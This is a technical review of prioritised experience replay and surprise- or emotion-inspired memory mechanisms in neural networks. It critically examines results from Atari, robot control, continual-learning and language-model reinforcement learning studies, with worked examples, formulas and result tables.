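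These results don't show that surprise alone was responsible. The method also gives new experiences the highest priority, and Schaul and colleagues noticed that recent experiences tend to have larger errors, so the program replayed newer experiences more often as well as more surprising ones. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) tested a deep Q-network that drew recent experiences more often without measuring surprise. Across 56 Atari games, this improved its average performance over the course of training by 18.9% compared with uniform replay.

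Extreme events were also unlikely to dominate, because the Atari programs clipped every reward and prediction error to between −1 and 1. A loss of 1,000 points therefore counted the same as a loss of one point.

### The 50-state chain

Later studies had mixed results. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, using a task that should suit prioritised replay. The program starts at the left end of a chain of 50 states and can step left or right. The only reward is one point for reaching the right end, so a good replay rule should quickly pass the value of that reward back along the chain.

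The researchers compared uniform replay with three kinds of prioritised replay. The first was the original algorithm. The second, a "naive" version, drew experiences in proportion to their errors, with no exponent or importance weights. The third, an "expected" version, used an estimate of the average error in each state, so that a single lucky or unlucky outcome would matter less.

In the prediction task, the program moved at random and only had to learn how much reward to expect from each state. When it stored these values in a lookup table, with one entry per state, all three kinds of prioritised replay needed fewer experiences than uniform replay to learn them. When it used a small neural network instead, the original and expected versions still beat uniform replay, but by less. The naive version's predictions got worse early in training before recovering.

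Panahi and colleagues suggest that this early failure comes from over-generalisation. The naive version keeps replaying the step that earns the reward. In a lookup table, this changes only the entry for the state just before the end. A network uses the same parameters for every state, so raising its prediction for that state can also raise its predictions for others. The prediction error compares each state's value with the predicted value of the next state, so these inflated predictions create new errors in neighbouring states. The program then replays those states more often, which spreads the mistake further along the chain.

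They tested this explanation with a target network, an older copy of the network used to make the predictions for next states. If the program updates the copy only occasionally, an inflated prediction can't immediately feed into other targets. The early rise in error shrank as the updates became less frequent, as it should if the explanation is right. But less frequent updates also slow the useful spread of value back from the reward, so the naive version then had only a small advantage over uniform replay.

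Prioritised replay did less well when the program had to learn how to reach the reward. With a lookup table, the original algorithm only matched uniform replay, and the other two versions did worse. With neural networks, results varied so much between runs that 50 runs per method were too few to show which was better. In four further tasks, including balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, no form of prioritised replay improved on uniform replay over 100 runs each.

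Most programs can draw the same high-priority experience several times in one batch, which wastes part of the batch. Preventing this is a simple change, and when Panahi and colleagues tried it with lookup tables, the naive version improved and nearly overtook uniform replay at reaching the reward. The change made little difference with neural networks.

### A hidden change to the loss

Prioritised replay also changes the loss that the program effectively minimises, unless the program fully corrects for the unequal sampling. Suppose it uses the usual squared loss, ½*δ*², whose gradient with respect to the prediction has size |*δ*|. If the program also draws experiences in proportion to |*δ*|, an experience's total influence grows with |*δ*| × |*δ*|, or *δ*², which is the size of the gradient of a cubed loss, ⅓|*δ*|³. So prioritised replay with a squared loss has the same average effect as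 uniform replay with a cubed loss, apart from a constant factor.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) use this equivalence in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* to explain why prioritised replay can speed up early learning. When errors are large, a cubed loss produces larger updates than a squared loss. In their example, 1,000 training cases each start with an error of 2, and the cubed loss reduces the total error from 2,000 to 570 sooner than the squared loss does. Once errors are well below 1, the cubed loss produces smaller updates and the advantage disappears.

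With the exponents included, Fujimoto and colleagues show that prioritised replay turns a squared loss into one with the power

2 + *α* × (1 − *β*)

The power is 3 when *α* is 1 and there is no correction, and 2 with full correction. When the same action can have different outcomes, the power affects which value the program learns to predict. A power of 2 (squared loss) gives the average outcome, a power of 1 (absolute loss) gives the median, and a power above 2 pulls the prediction towards rarer and more extreme outcomes.

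Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether changing the loss could replace prioritised replay. They designed a corrected form of prioritised replay, worked out the loss that would have the same average effect under uniform replay, and tested both on five simulated robots. In the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, ordinary uniform replay scored 6,437 on average, the original prioritised replay scored 5,629, the corrected version scored 7,856, and uniform replay with the changed loss scored 8,266. The last two did not differ meaningfully across the five tasks, so the improvement came from the loss rather than from drawing some experiences more often.

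The order of replay did seem to matter in tests on ten Atari games. The corrected version beat the original prioritised replay on nine of them, while uniform replay with the changed loss did worse than the original on six. Fujimoto and colleagues think the order matters here because some Atari games have rare rewards or require longer planning.

### Why random noise looks like surprise

Like the Pearce-Hall rule, priority based on prediction error can't distinguish random noise from a mistake the program could correct. A program that has learned the exact odds of a slot machine still has a prediction error after every spin.

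Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested this with a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives 2 points. The risky action gives 100 points with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1 point and the program should learn to avoid it.

Suppose the program has taken the risky action 100 times, won once, and correctly predicts 1 point. The win has a prediction error of 99, and each of the 99 losses has an error of 1. With *α* at 1, the win has as much priority as all the losses together, so the program replays it half the time. Without importance weights, the prediction rises until it settles at about 9.1 points, which makes the risky action look much better than the safe one.

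With *α* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, the values Schaul and colleagues used at the start of training, the prediction settles at about 3.3. This is above the 2 points from the safe action, and it falls below 2 only when *β* rises above about 0.7. These figures assume that all priorities are up to date and the weights are unscaled, but the experiment showed the same pattern. Prioritised replay learned to choose the safe action as *β* rose during training, but its average reward over the whole of training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 for uniform replay. When Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof kept *β* at 1 throughout, this gap almost disappeared.

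They also changed the rewards in five small games modelled on Atari. Whenever the program earned points during training, it had a 2% chance of losing 30 points and otherwise received a small bonus, so the average reward stayed the same. The table shows average scores over training, measured in the games without these penalties. The method in the "corrected" column uses priority to choose a type of situation and action, then draws at random from the stored outcomes of that type.

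| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Prioritised replay performed badly in four of the five games. Schaul and colleagues' Atari programs would have clipped each of these penalties to −1, so the original tests could hardly have revealed the problem. The corrected method recovered most of the lost performance, but it did not clearly beat uniform replay in any game, and it did worse in Freeway. Each result comes from only five runs, but the largest differences are many times bigger than the variation between runs.

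Panahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their expected version of prioritised replay, which averages the errors. Averaging made the method more robust when the reward at the end of the chain was noisy. It also led to fewer sudden collapses in performance in a task where the program sometimes fell off a cliff and took a large penalty. But with neural networks, the expected version did not generally beat uniform replay, even in tasks with little noise. Noise can therefore harm prioritised replay, but removing it isn't enough to make the method better than uniform replay.

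Another remedy is to base priority on how much an experience's error has fallen since its last replay. For a slot machine, that drop would be close to zero on average. Schaul and colleagues tried this and found no improvement, but their games had very little randomness, so the method had little chance to help.

### Outdated priorities and poor coverage

Every learning step changes the network's predictions for many experiences, but the program recalculates the priorities of only those in the current batch. With a million experiences in the buffer and 32 in a batch, almost all the priorities are out of date. An experience may keep a high priority long after the network's prediction for it has improved, or a low one after the prediction has become worse.

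Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this by training small networks to fit a noisy curve that oscillated rapidly on one side and slowly on the other. Prioritised sampling should help here because the rapid side takes longer to learn. It did help when the program recalculated every priority after each step. When the program recalculated only the priorities of examples in the batch, as the standard method does, performance was much worse and could fall below that of uniform sampling. Updating every priority also helped in Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car.

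Panahi and colleagues found less benefit from recalculating priorities. On the chain, recalculating every priority as often as every ten steps helped the naive version slightly with lookup tables and did not help with neural networks. In Mountain Car, combining it with the rule against duplicates in a batch still gave no advantage over uniform replay. Fresh priorities may have mattered more for Pan and colleagues because they used a much smaller network, in which each step is likely to disturb more of the other predictions. In any case, recalculating every priority takes too much computation for a large buffer.

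A replay rule also can't draw an experience that the program has never had. Pan and colleagues call this insufficient coverage. When they trained on only 400 points from the noisy curve, even prioritised sampling with fresh priorities had a much smaller advantage. In a simple navigation task, the buffer contained little from large parts of the space early in training, no matter how the program sampled from it.

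To solve this, they generated imaginary situations where the prediction error was likely to be large, then used a model of the environment to predict what would happen next. This covered more of the possible situations and beat ordinary prioritised replay on several small control tasks. In most of these tests the program had a perfect model of its environment, which a real robot would not have. The method is closer to prioritised sweeping than to replay, since it no longer depends on what the program remembers.

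### How often each experience is replayed

Korniak and colleagues tested replay rules in programs with very different training schedules. Some programs take ten learning steps for each new experience, while others collect data from many simulations in parallel and take only one learning step for every 64 steps of experience. The researchers call the number of replayed experiences per new one the replay volume. The choice of which experiences to replay matters more when this volume is low, because the program may use each experience only a few times. When it is high, uniform replay reaches most of the useful experiences anyway.

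Prioritised replay did about as well as uniform replay in 29 simulated humanoid tasks with parallel data collection, even though the replay volume was low. It gave a modest improvement in a program that learned 20 humanoid tasks together, but took substantially more computing time because the program had to keep updating its list of priorities.

A simpler rule did better in both settings. It favours recent experiences and ignores prediction error. In a full buffer, the probability of replaying an experience doubles with each tenth of the way from the oldest to the newest, so the newest is about 1,000 times as likely to be replayed as the oldest. In the parallel simulations, agents using this rule learned up to 1.35 times as fast as those using uniform replay. Its advantage was only 1.2% with a high replay volume on a different set of tasks.

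Performance also depends on how heavily a rule concentrates replay on a small part of the buffer. Korniak and colleagues compared three rules that drew equally recent experiences on average. Compared with uniform replay, the smooth rule performed 12.9% better, one that kept only the newest 300,000 experiences performed 4.6% better, and one that concentrated more heavily on a small part of the buffer performed 41.4% worse. This suggests that following even a useful priority signal too closely can hurt performance more than it helps.

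### Where priority has clearly helped

The Blind Cliffwalk suggests that prioritised replay should help most when successes are rare and the program can learn a lot from them. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports a large gain of this kind on DoorKey, a task in which the program must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. After a million steps, the program succeeded 20% of the time with uniform replay and 76% with prioritised replay. On another task, Scene-5, the success rates were 44% and 62%.

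Prioritising replay by a score from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, raised success to 100% on DoorKey and 88% on Scene-5. Multiplying this score by the size of the prediction error made no difference on DoorKey and raised success on Scene-5 to 94%. Prediction error helped in both tasks, but it was not the best available guide to what to replay. Each figure comes from five runs.

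Priority can also help when the stored experiences don't match what the program will face later. Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after removing 99% of the examples of 0 to 4, then tested it on all ten digits equally. Prioritised sampling beat uniform sampling and performed nearly as well as giving the rare digits 100 times as much weight. They used no importance weights, which at full correction would have restored the average update of the unbalanced training set, where the rare digits had little influence.

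Importance weights are therefore right only when the buffer reflects how often things will happen in future. The gambling program needed them because wins really were rare, but the digit program did better without them because 3s were rare only in training.

### Which experiences to keep

Surprise has worked less well as a rule for choosing which experiences to keep. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car on five kinds of road junction, one after another, with 10,000 experiences of each. A buffer that held only the latest 1,000 experiences soon contained nothing from earlier junctions, and the network forgot how to handle them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An unlimited buffer prevented it.

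Isele and Cosgun added a limited long-term store and tried four rules for filling it:

- Surprise keeps the experiences with the largest unsigned prediction errors.
- Reward keeps those followed by the largest total future reward or penalty.
- Distribution matching gives each experience a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers.
- Coverage discards experiences that have many close neighbours in the store.

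Distribution matching amounts to keeping a random sample of all experiences so far. A buffer with room for 1,000 would hold about 200 from each junction once all 50,000 have occurred.

The network still forgot the earlier junctions with the surprise and reward rules, but not with distribution matching or coverage. Distribution matching did slightly better than coverage, and it also did best at moving between rooms and recognising digits. Surprise worked fairly well for the digits. The driving results average only three runs, but the pattern for distribution matching was similar in all three settings.

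Isele and Cosgun explain that a large error marks something the network has not yet learned. Replaying an experience with a large error may be a good way to learn from it, but keeping that experience does little to preserve what the network already knows. Keeping only experiences with large rewards discards the earlier steps that made those rewards possible.

Random retention can keep too few examples of a rare task. In another test, the car had 2,000 experiences of turning right and then 25,000 of crossing a six-lane road. A random sample would give right turns about 7% of the store. Selecting for coverage kept more of them, and the car remained better at turning right than it did with random retention. If the rare task matters as much as the common one, the mix of experiences in the store should not simply match how often each task occurred.

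These results also suggest a limit to using arousal to decide what to keep. When the store is small, keeping an extreme event means discarding an ordinary one, and the learner may need ordinary events to stay good at familiar tasks.

### Reward, surprise and arousal are different signals

High reward, high surprise and high arousal can occur together, but prioritising by one will not select the same experiences as prioritising by another. "Surprise" can also mean several things. *Reward Prediction Error Prioritisation in Experience Replay* (Yamani, Xing and colleagues, 2025) bases priority only on the difference between the immediate reward and the reward the network predicted. The usual prediction error, *δ*, also includes changes in predicted future reward.

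In this example, a program in a maze gets 10 points for reaching the exit, and later rewards count in full. The table shows the size of each signal for three separate events.

| Event | Immediate-reward error | Usual prediction error | Future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds a corridor that it knows leads to the exit, having expected nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| It reaches the exit and gets the 10 points it expected | 0 | 0 | 10 |
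| It reaches the exit and unexpectedly gets nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Yamani and colleagues' rule would give the corridor almost no priority, even though finding it should change the program's route. But the rule is less affected by errors in the network's long-range predictions, which are often poor early in training.

They tested it on six simulated robots with two learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. It had the highest average score of six replay methods in five of the six tasks with TD3 and four with SAC. Its average score was higher than random replay's in all 12 comparisons. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 9,572 with TD3, compared with 6,036 for random replay.

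The evidence is weaker than this record suggests. With ten runs per method, the margins of error were wide and overlapped with those of random replay in every comparison. On HalfCheetah, they were about ±2,900 and ±3,200 points. The method also trains its network to predict the next situation and the next reward, which may improve learning regardless of the replay rule. One of the random-replay scores is almost certainly a copying error, since the same figure, 5,177.45, appears for the humanoid robot under both algorithms.

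Brains may combine several of these signals. Schaul and colleagues cite studies in which rats seemed to replay experiences more often if the experiences involved a reward or a large prediction error. They also cite one in which the direction of the error mattered. When they gave positive errors more priority than negative ones in their own program, the results were inconclusive.

None of these rules measures arousal, which can be high when an event is fully expected and low when it is a surprise. Tests of surprise-based replay therefore can't show whether a signal that worked like arousal would do better or worse.

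## Does prioritised replay help in training language models?

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models, but most programs that do it have no replay buffer. They train on each of the model's attempts once and then discard it. Researchers who added a buffer found that replaying recent attempts can save computation or modestly improve results, while replaying old ones can make the model worse. The evidence that ranking the attempts also helps is weaker.

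### Scoring attempts against each other

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Developers then often train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt earns a reward *r*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then gets an advantage:

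*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common. When Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, about two thirds of its groups of eight attempts were all right or all wrong.

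Those wasted attempts take a lot of time. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts generating attempts at around 80% of total training time. A program could therefore save a lot of time by choosing better problems or reusing good attempts.

### Ranking problems

Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, gives each problem the priority

*ω* = *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of recent attempts that succeeded. This is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The program stores these scores but not the attempts. It picks the problems with the highest priorities, generates new attempts at them and updates their scores, so it revisits problems without replaying old experiences.

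The formula applies to a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by *σ*, which Fatemi used. Dividing by *σ* makes the average squared advantage 1 for every problem with mixed results, so this argument is no longer a reason to favour problems that the model solves half the time.

Fatemi tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, using 1,000 maths problems. Each of the 250 training steps used four problems, and a run that chose them at random used every problem once. The prioritised run scored higher at almost every check on two sets of competition-style problems, though it used at most 600 of the training problems. Unseen problems started with a priority of 0.2, which is lower than the priority of any problem the model solved in three, four or five of eight attempts. The program therefore kept returning to such problems once it had found them, even though it chose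 one batch in eight at random.

In longer runs, the prioritised program's scores fluctuated and stopped improving much. Fatemi suspects that the program had seen too few problems or that its learning rate was too high. High-priority problems produce larger advantages and therefore larger learning steps. Both runs used the same learning rate, so some of the prioritised program's early lead may have come from these larger steps. Fatemi calls the experiment a proof of concept and did not repeat it with different random seeds.

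### Ranking stored attempts by reward and age

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, store whole attempts, including any searches or moves the model made along the way. The priority of attempt *i* is

*p*ᵢ = (|*r*ᵢ| + *ε*) × *e*^(−*Δ*ᵢ/*τ*)

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *ε* is a small constant and *Δ*ᵢ is the attempt's age in training steps. The constant *τ* sets how fast priority fades. At its usual value of 500, priority halves about every 347 steps.

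They compared this rule with training without replay and with prioritised replay that had no age discount. The models had 7 billion parameters for the search and AIME tasks, 3 billion for the tasks with images and 0.5 billion for the rest. The table shows each method's best score during training. Sokoban has its own points scale, and the other figures are shares of problems solved.

| Task | No replay | Priority without age discount | Priority with age discount |
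|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME competition maths | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban box-pushing puzzle, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake navigation, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake navigation, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

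Without the discount, prioritised replay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks, though only slightly worse on hard Sokoban. With the discount, three of the gains were large and some were tiny. On the text version of FrozenLake, variants with *τ* at 500 peaked between 0.266 and 0.305, so a gain of 0.008 could easily be noise. Replay also gave no real benefit on two other tasks, one that the model learned quickly without replay and one on which the model already scored over 93%.

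Ma and colleagues explain the failure by how quickly a language model changes. An old attempt records what an earlier version of the model did. A program can correct for this by multiplying the attempt's effect by *ρ*, the probability that the current model would produce it divided by the probability that the earlier one would. As the two versions diverge, a few attempts get a very large *ρ* and most get almost none. The *n* stored attempts are then worth only as much as a smaller number of new ones:

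effective number = *n* / (1 + variance of *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 4 for a quarter of 100 attempts and 0 for the rest, the variance is 3 and the effective number is 25. Ma and colleagues show that this number can't exceed *n* × *e*^(−*D*), where *D* is a standard measure of how far apart the two versions are. They assume that *D* grows by the same amount with every training step, which gives the exponential discount. The assumption is rough, so *τ* has to be tuned for each task. On simple Sokoban, the best score was 2.30 with *τ* at 500, 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500, which was as bad as with no discount. Older attempts could be given more weight on text FrozenLake, where the best result came with *τ* at 1,000 and the result at 1,500 was almost as good.

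They call the problem "priority staleness", because old attempts keep a high priority after they have stopped being useful. But the calculation above is about the attempts, not their priorities, and would apply equally if the program drew attempts at random. These experiments used the size of the reward as the priority, which stays fixed, unlike the prediction errors that the original algorithm updates.

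The main comparison also has no version that discounts old attempts but ignores reward, so it is good evidence for replaying recent attempts but can't show that favouring large rewards helps. Part of the gain over no replay may come from more training, since the programs with replay trained on two extra batches for every round of new attempts.

Ma and colleagues also use priority to decide what to delete when the buffer is full. In preliminary experiments outside language modelling, Korniak and colleagues tried discarding experiences by predicted value, advantage or novelty, but none of these rules worked better than discarding the oldest ones.

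### Ranking single attempts by advantage

Yoo and colleagues use the size of an attempt's advantage, |*A*|, as its priority. If *k* of *G* attempts at a problem are correct, the priorities are

correct attempt: √((*G* − *k*) / *k*)

wrong attempt: √(*k* / (*G* − *k*))

With eight attempts, this rule and Fatemi's favour different problems:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Fatemi's priority for the problem | Yoo and colleagues' priority for each correct attempt | Yoo and colleagues' priority for each wrong attempt |
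|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 2.65 |

Fatemi prioritises problems that the model solves half the time. Yoo and colleagues instead prioritise rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. They argue that new attempts already include plenty from groups with an even mix of successes and failures, so replay is more useful for the rare outcomes.

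Their program deletes every attempt more than ten training steps old. Each batch contains all the new attempts with a non-zero advantage, plus half as many replayed ones. The program draws the replayed attempts with probability proportional to √|*A*|, where *A* is the advantage. It uses no importance weights, because a full correction would cancel the extra emphasis on rare attempts. An attempt keeps its original advantage, since updating it would mean generating the whole group again.

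They trained three Qwen3 models on about 40,000 maths problems for 200 steps, with three runs per method, and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The two simpler forms of replay in the table draw whole groups from a pool of new and old attempts. One draws at random, and the other prioritises groups with a large *σ*. Ranking problems by *σ* gives the same order as Fatemi's formula. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

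| Model size (parameters) | No replay | Random replay | Priority by *σ* | Priority by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.18 | 11.30 | 11.43 | 11.79 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.86 | 15.77 | 15.80 | 16.46 |
| 4 billion | 27.77 | 26.94 | 25.95 | 29.43 |

The gain of 1.66 points for the largest model is the least certain, because the three runs with advantage priority had a standard deviation of 2.25. The program with replay also trained on more text per step. When Yoo and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter models after equal training computation, the one with replay led by 0.75 points on the four hardest sets. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no gain (29.97 against 29.84). Yoo and colleagues suggest this model had relatively fewer problems that it solved only rarely, but they also used a smaller batch for that run.

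Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, help separate the effect of priority from that of replay. In single runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 15.75% without replay, 16.19% with random replay of recent single attempts and 16.58% with advantage priority, so about half of this small gain came from replay alone. Priority made more difference to the share of problems the model solved at least once in 8 or 16 tries, which was 27.64% without replay, 28.96% with random replay and 32.35% with priority. The 32.35% was probably a lucky result, since the average over three runs was 30.32%.

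Keeping all the new attempts in each batch mattered more for the 4-billion-parameter model. When the program drew the whole batch from a mixed pool, still using advantage priority, accuracy fell to 23.54%, compared with 26.71% without replay.

### How quickly attempts go stale

Yoo and colleagues agree with Ma and colleagues that old attempts are harmful. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 reduced accuracy from 16.58% to 15.28%, below the accuracy without replay. But the two teams' results suggest very different timescales. Ma and colleagues found large gains with *τ* at 500, where an attempt 60 steps old keeps 89% of its priority. The tasks and training methods differed, and a step may not change the model by the same amount in both studies, so neither timescale is a general guide.

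Fatemi's program has a milder form of this issue. Its attempts are always new, but its scores can be out of date, especially for low-priority problems it hasn't tried recently. A problem that was once impossible may have become useful while its score stayed the same. Fatemi therefore keeps solved and unsolved problems in separate pools and retests a few from time to time.

Several other studies support replaying recent attempts, but not necessarily ranking them. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) argues that training only on new attempts is wasteful when generating them takes a lot of computation. Tian and colleagues found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's attempts slowed learning, so they limited the share and age of replayed attempts and gave them less weight. Their system, which picked attempts to replay at random and also scheduled the hardware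 better, processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as existing systems, and the models performed about as well or better.

The evidence for ranking is less direct. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, 2026) reports average gains of 3.5 points on maths and 7.6 on general tests over training without replay, across five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method organises and prioritises past attempts but also changes the training objective, so we can't attribute the gains to priority alone. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a signal closer to the original algorithm's prediction error. Their model predicts in words what will follow from an action, and the program replays experiences with a high prediction loss more often. They say this helped but report no comparison without it. The effect on sampling was also weak, since an experience with ten times the loss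 was only 1.26 times as likely to be drawn.

### Learnability and importance

Priorities based on success rate or advantage measure how much the model can currently learn from a problem or attempt, not how much the answer matters. If a model correctly answers a trivia question and a question about the lethal dose of a drug in four of eight attempts each, both rules give the two questions the same priority. If the model then gets the lethal dose wrong every time, that question's priority drops to zero, although a person would probably consider it the more important mistake. In terms of Mattar and Daw's theory of replay, these rules roughly estimate gain but not need.

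The reward-based priority is somewhat closer to arousal, because it can be high for both very good and very bad outcomes, whether or not the model expected them. It could reflect importance if designers set larger rewards and penalties where more was at stake. But in Ma and colleagues' tasks, the rewards only measured success at questions, puzzles and games.

Arousal also seems to help memories last, but Ma and colleagues' discount lowers the priority of every attempt at the same rate, however large its reward. Yoo and colleagues' program deletes even the most informative attempt after ten steps. Favouring recent attempts makes sense when old ones can mislead a model that has since changed, but it means that neither buffer can preserve a rare experience that would be useful much later.

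## Do amygdala-inspired components improve neural networks?

Replay rules change which experiences a network trains on. Some researchers have instead changed the network's design, adding components modelled on emotion or surprise that control how strongly it learns, stores or retrieves each item. Some of these systems perform well, but there is little evidence that the added components are responsible. Researchers tested two of the systems with and without them and found almost no difference.

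### A loss scaled by valence

*A brain-inspired framework for memory prioritization in neural networks based on valence*, by Zbaranska, Rajeev and colleagues, combines three components. The first is a loss that grows with the magnitude of an item's valence. The second, inspired by the amygdala, learns a valence embedding, a list of numbers representing the item's emotional character. The third, inspired by the hippocampus, feeds these embeddings into attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier item contributes to the network's current output. Because the loss ignores whether valence is positive or negative, its weighting is closer to arousal than to valence in the psychological sense.

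The team reports better long-term retention of high-salience information in spatial, episodic and language tasks. The framework also reduced the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, in which language models make poor use of information from the middle of a long text.

The weighted loss could produce much of the improved retention without the other two components. For one item it is

loss = −|*v*| × log *p*

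where |*v*| is the magnitude of the item's valence and *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose two words follow the same cue equally often, one with |*v*| = 4 and the other with |*v*| = 1. Ordinary training would settle on a probability of 0.5 for each, but the weighted loss is lowest when the emotional word gets 0.8 and the dull one 0.2. The unweighted loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.22 for the emotional word and rises from 0.69 to 1.61 for the dull one. The network has learned the emotional word better, but its average prediction is worse and it overestimates how often that word occurs. If the cues were different and the network had room to learn both words, the weight would mainly affect how fast it learned each one.

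Better memory for high-valence items is close to guaranteed when the same labels set the weights and define success. It becomes informative when scores for low-valence items are reported too, or when the task is scored without reference to valence. The lost-in-the-middle result could meet the second condition, unless the information the model had to find was also labelled high-valence, which would have shown the model where to look.

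Two controls would help isolate the effect of emotion. One is a network with the weighted loss but without either brain-inspired module. The other is the full network trained with the valence labels shuffled among the items. If that network retains items with high shuffled labels as well as the original retains items with high real labels, the benefit comes from giving some items more weight in the loss, whatever their emotional content.

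Emotional information can also help simply because the task is about emotion. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe Affective GWR, a network that groups its memories by emotional as well as semantic similarity. It scored 51.1% on the EmotiW dataset and 89.3% on another dataset, while versions without emotion scored 46.1% and 80.0%. But EmotiW tests emotion recognition, so these gains don't show that emotion helps a network select what else to remember. Li and colleagues also report the objection that emotion is irrelevant to the core task of many AI systems, where an emotional module may only add complexity and computation.

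### Salience gates

Some designs need no emotional labels because they calculate salience from the network's own activity. Jeong (2026), in *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, adds components named after brain regions to a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. An "amygdaloid" gate controls how much the network writes to two memory banks:

*s* = *σ*(*w* × (*m* − *μ*))

*B* ← *γB* + *s* × *U*

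Here *m* is the size of the signal the network has just retrieved from memory and *μ* is the running average of that size. The network learns *w* during training, and *σ* scales the result to between 0 and 1. *U* is the proposed change to memory bank *B*, and *γ* makes older contents fade. If *w* is 2, the gate is 0.88 for a signal one unit above average, 0.5 for an average signal, and 0.12 for a signal one unit below average.

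It is unclear whether this gate favours new or familiar items. In one place Jeong treats a large retrieved signal as a sign of novelty, and in another as a sign that the memory already holds something relevant. The second interpretation seems more likely, since a memory should retrieve little for an item it has never stored. In that case a positive *w* would make the network write familiar items most strongly, the opposite of the intended effect. Training could reverse this by making *w* negative.

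Jeong tested seven versions of the network, adding most of the components one at a time. In the memory task, the network saw 32 arbitrary pairs of symbols and then had to complete four of them. Accuracy was 5.1% for an ordinary transformer, 5.3% for the version just before Jeong added the amygdaloid gate, and 5.0% for the version just after. All seven versions scored 100% on the other task, which only required adding one to a digit.

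Neither task was suitable for detecting a benefit, since one was too hard for every version and the other too easy. The ordinary transformer has no memory slots and recalled just as poorly, which counts against Jeong's explanation that there were too few slots. The pairs were also arbitrary, so there was no reason to store some more firmly than others. A component modelled on the prefrontal cortex cut the share of attention that went to the wrong memory bank from about 25% to 0.2%, but recall didn't improve.

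Other gates use prediction error directly. *MemRoadNet*, a system that detects drivable road in images, stores experiences with an "emotional valence" based on how accurate its predictions were, which is an ordinary error signal. In *AURA* (2026), a small network controls at which steps a robot's memory updates, using the size of the prediction error, the current input and what the memory last returned. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, because training can teach the gate to ignore errors that don't matter for the robot's actions.

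A surprise gate can save storage without improving accuracy. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) reports an image classifier that learned 1,000 classes in stages. It scored 83.7% when it stored and replayed every example, and 84.2% when it stored only high-surprise examples, which halved the number stored. The difference is small enough to be noise. Storing a random half might have worked as well, since storing just three examples per class gave 78.8%. Still, selecting by surprise worked better here than in Isele and Cosgun's simulated car, which forgot earlier junctions when it kept only surprising experiences.

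### Surprise in Titans

The best-known surprise-driven memory is Titans (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025). Attention requires much more computation over long texts because it compares each token, a word or part of a word, with every earlier one. Titans applies attention only to a limited stretch of text and adds a small neural network, *M*, as a long-term memory. *M*'s parameters keep changing as the system reads, even after ordinary training has finished.

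The system turns each token into a key *k* and a value *v*, and *M* learns to produce the value when given the key. Its loss is the squared distance between its output and the correct value:

*ℓ* = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The gradient of this loss, *g*, serves as the measure of surprise. The memory then changes in two steps:

*S* ← *ηS* − *θg*

*M* ← (1 − *α*)*M* + *S*

The new update *S* is a fraction *η* of the previous update plus a step that reduces the current error. *θ* sets how much the current surprise counts. The system then forgets some of the old memory by shrinking it by a fraction *α*, and adds the update. During training, the system learns how to choose all three numbers for each token.

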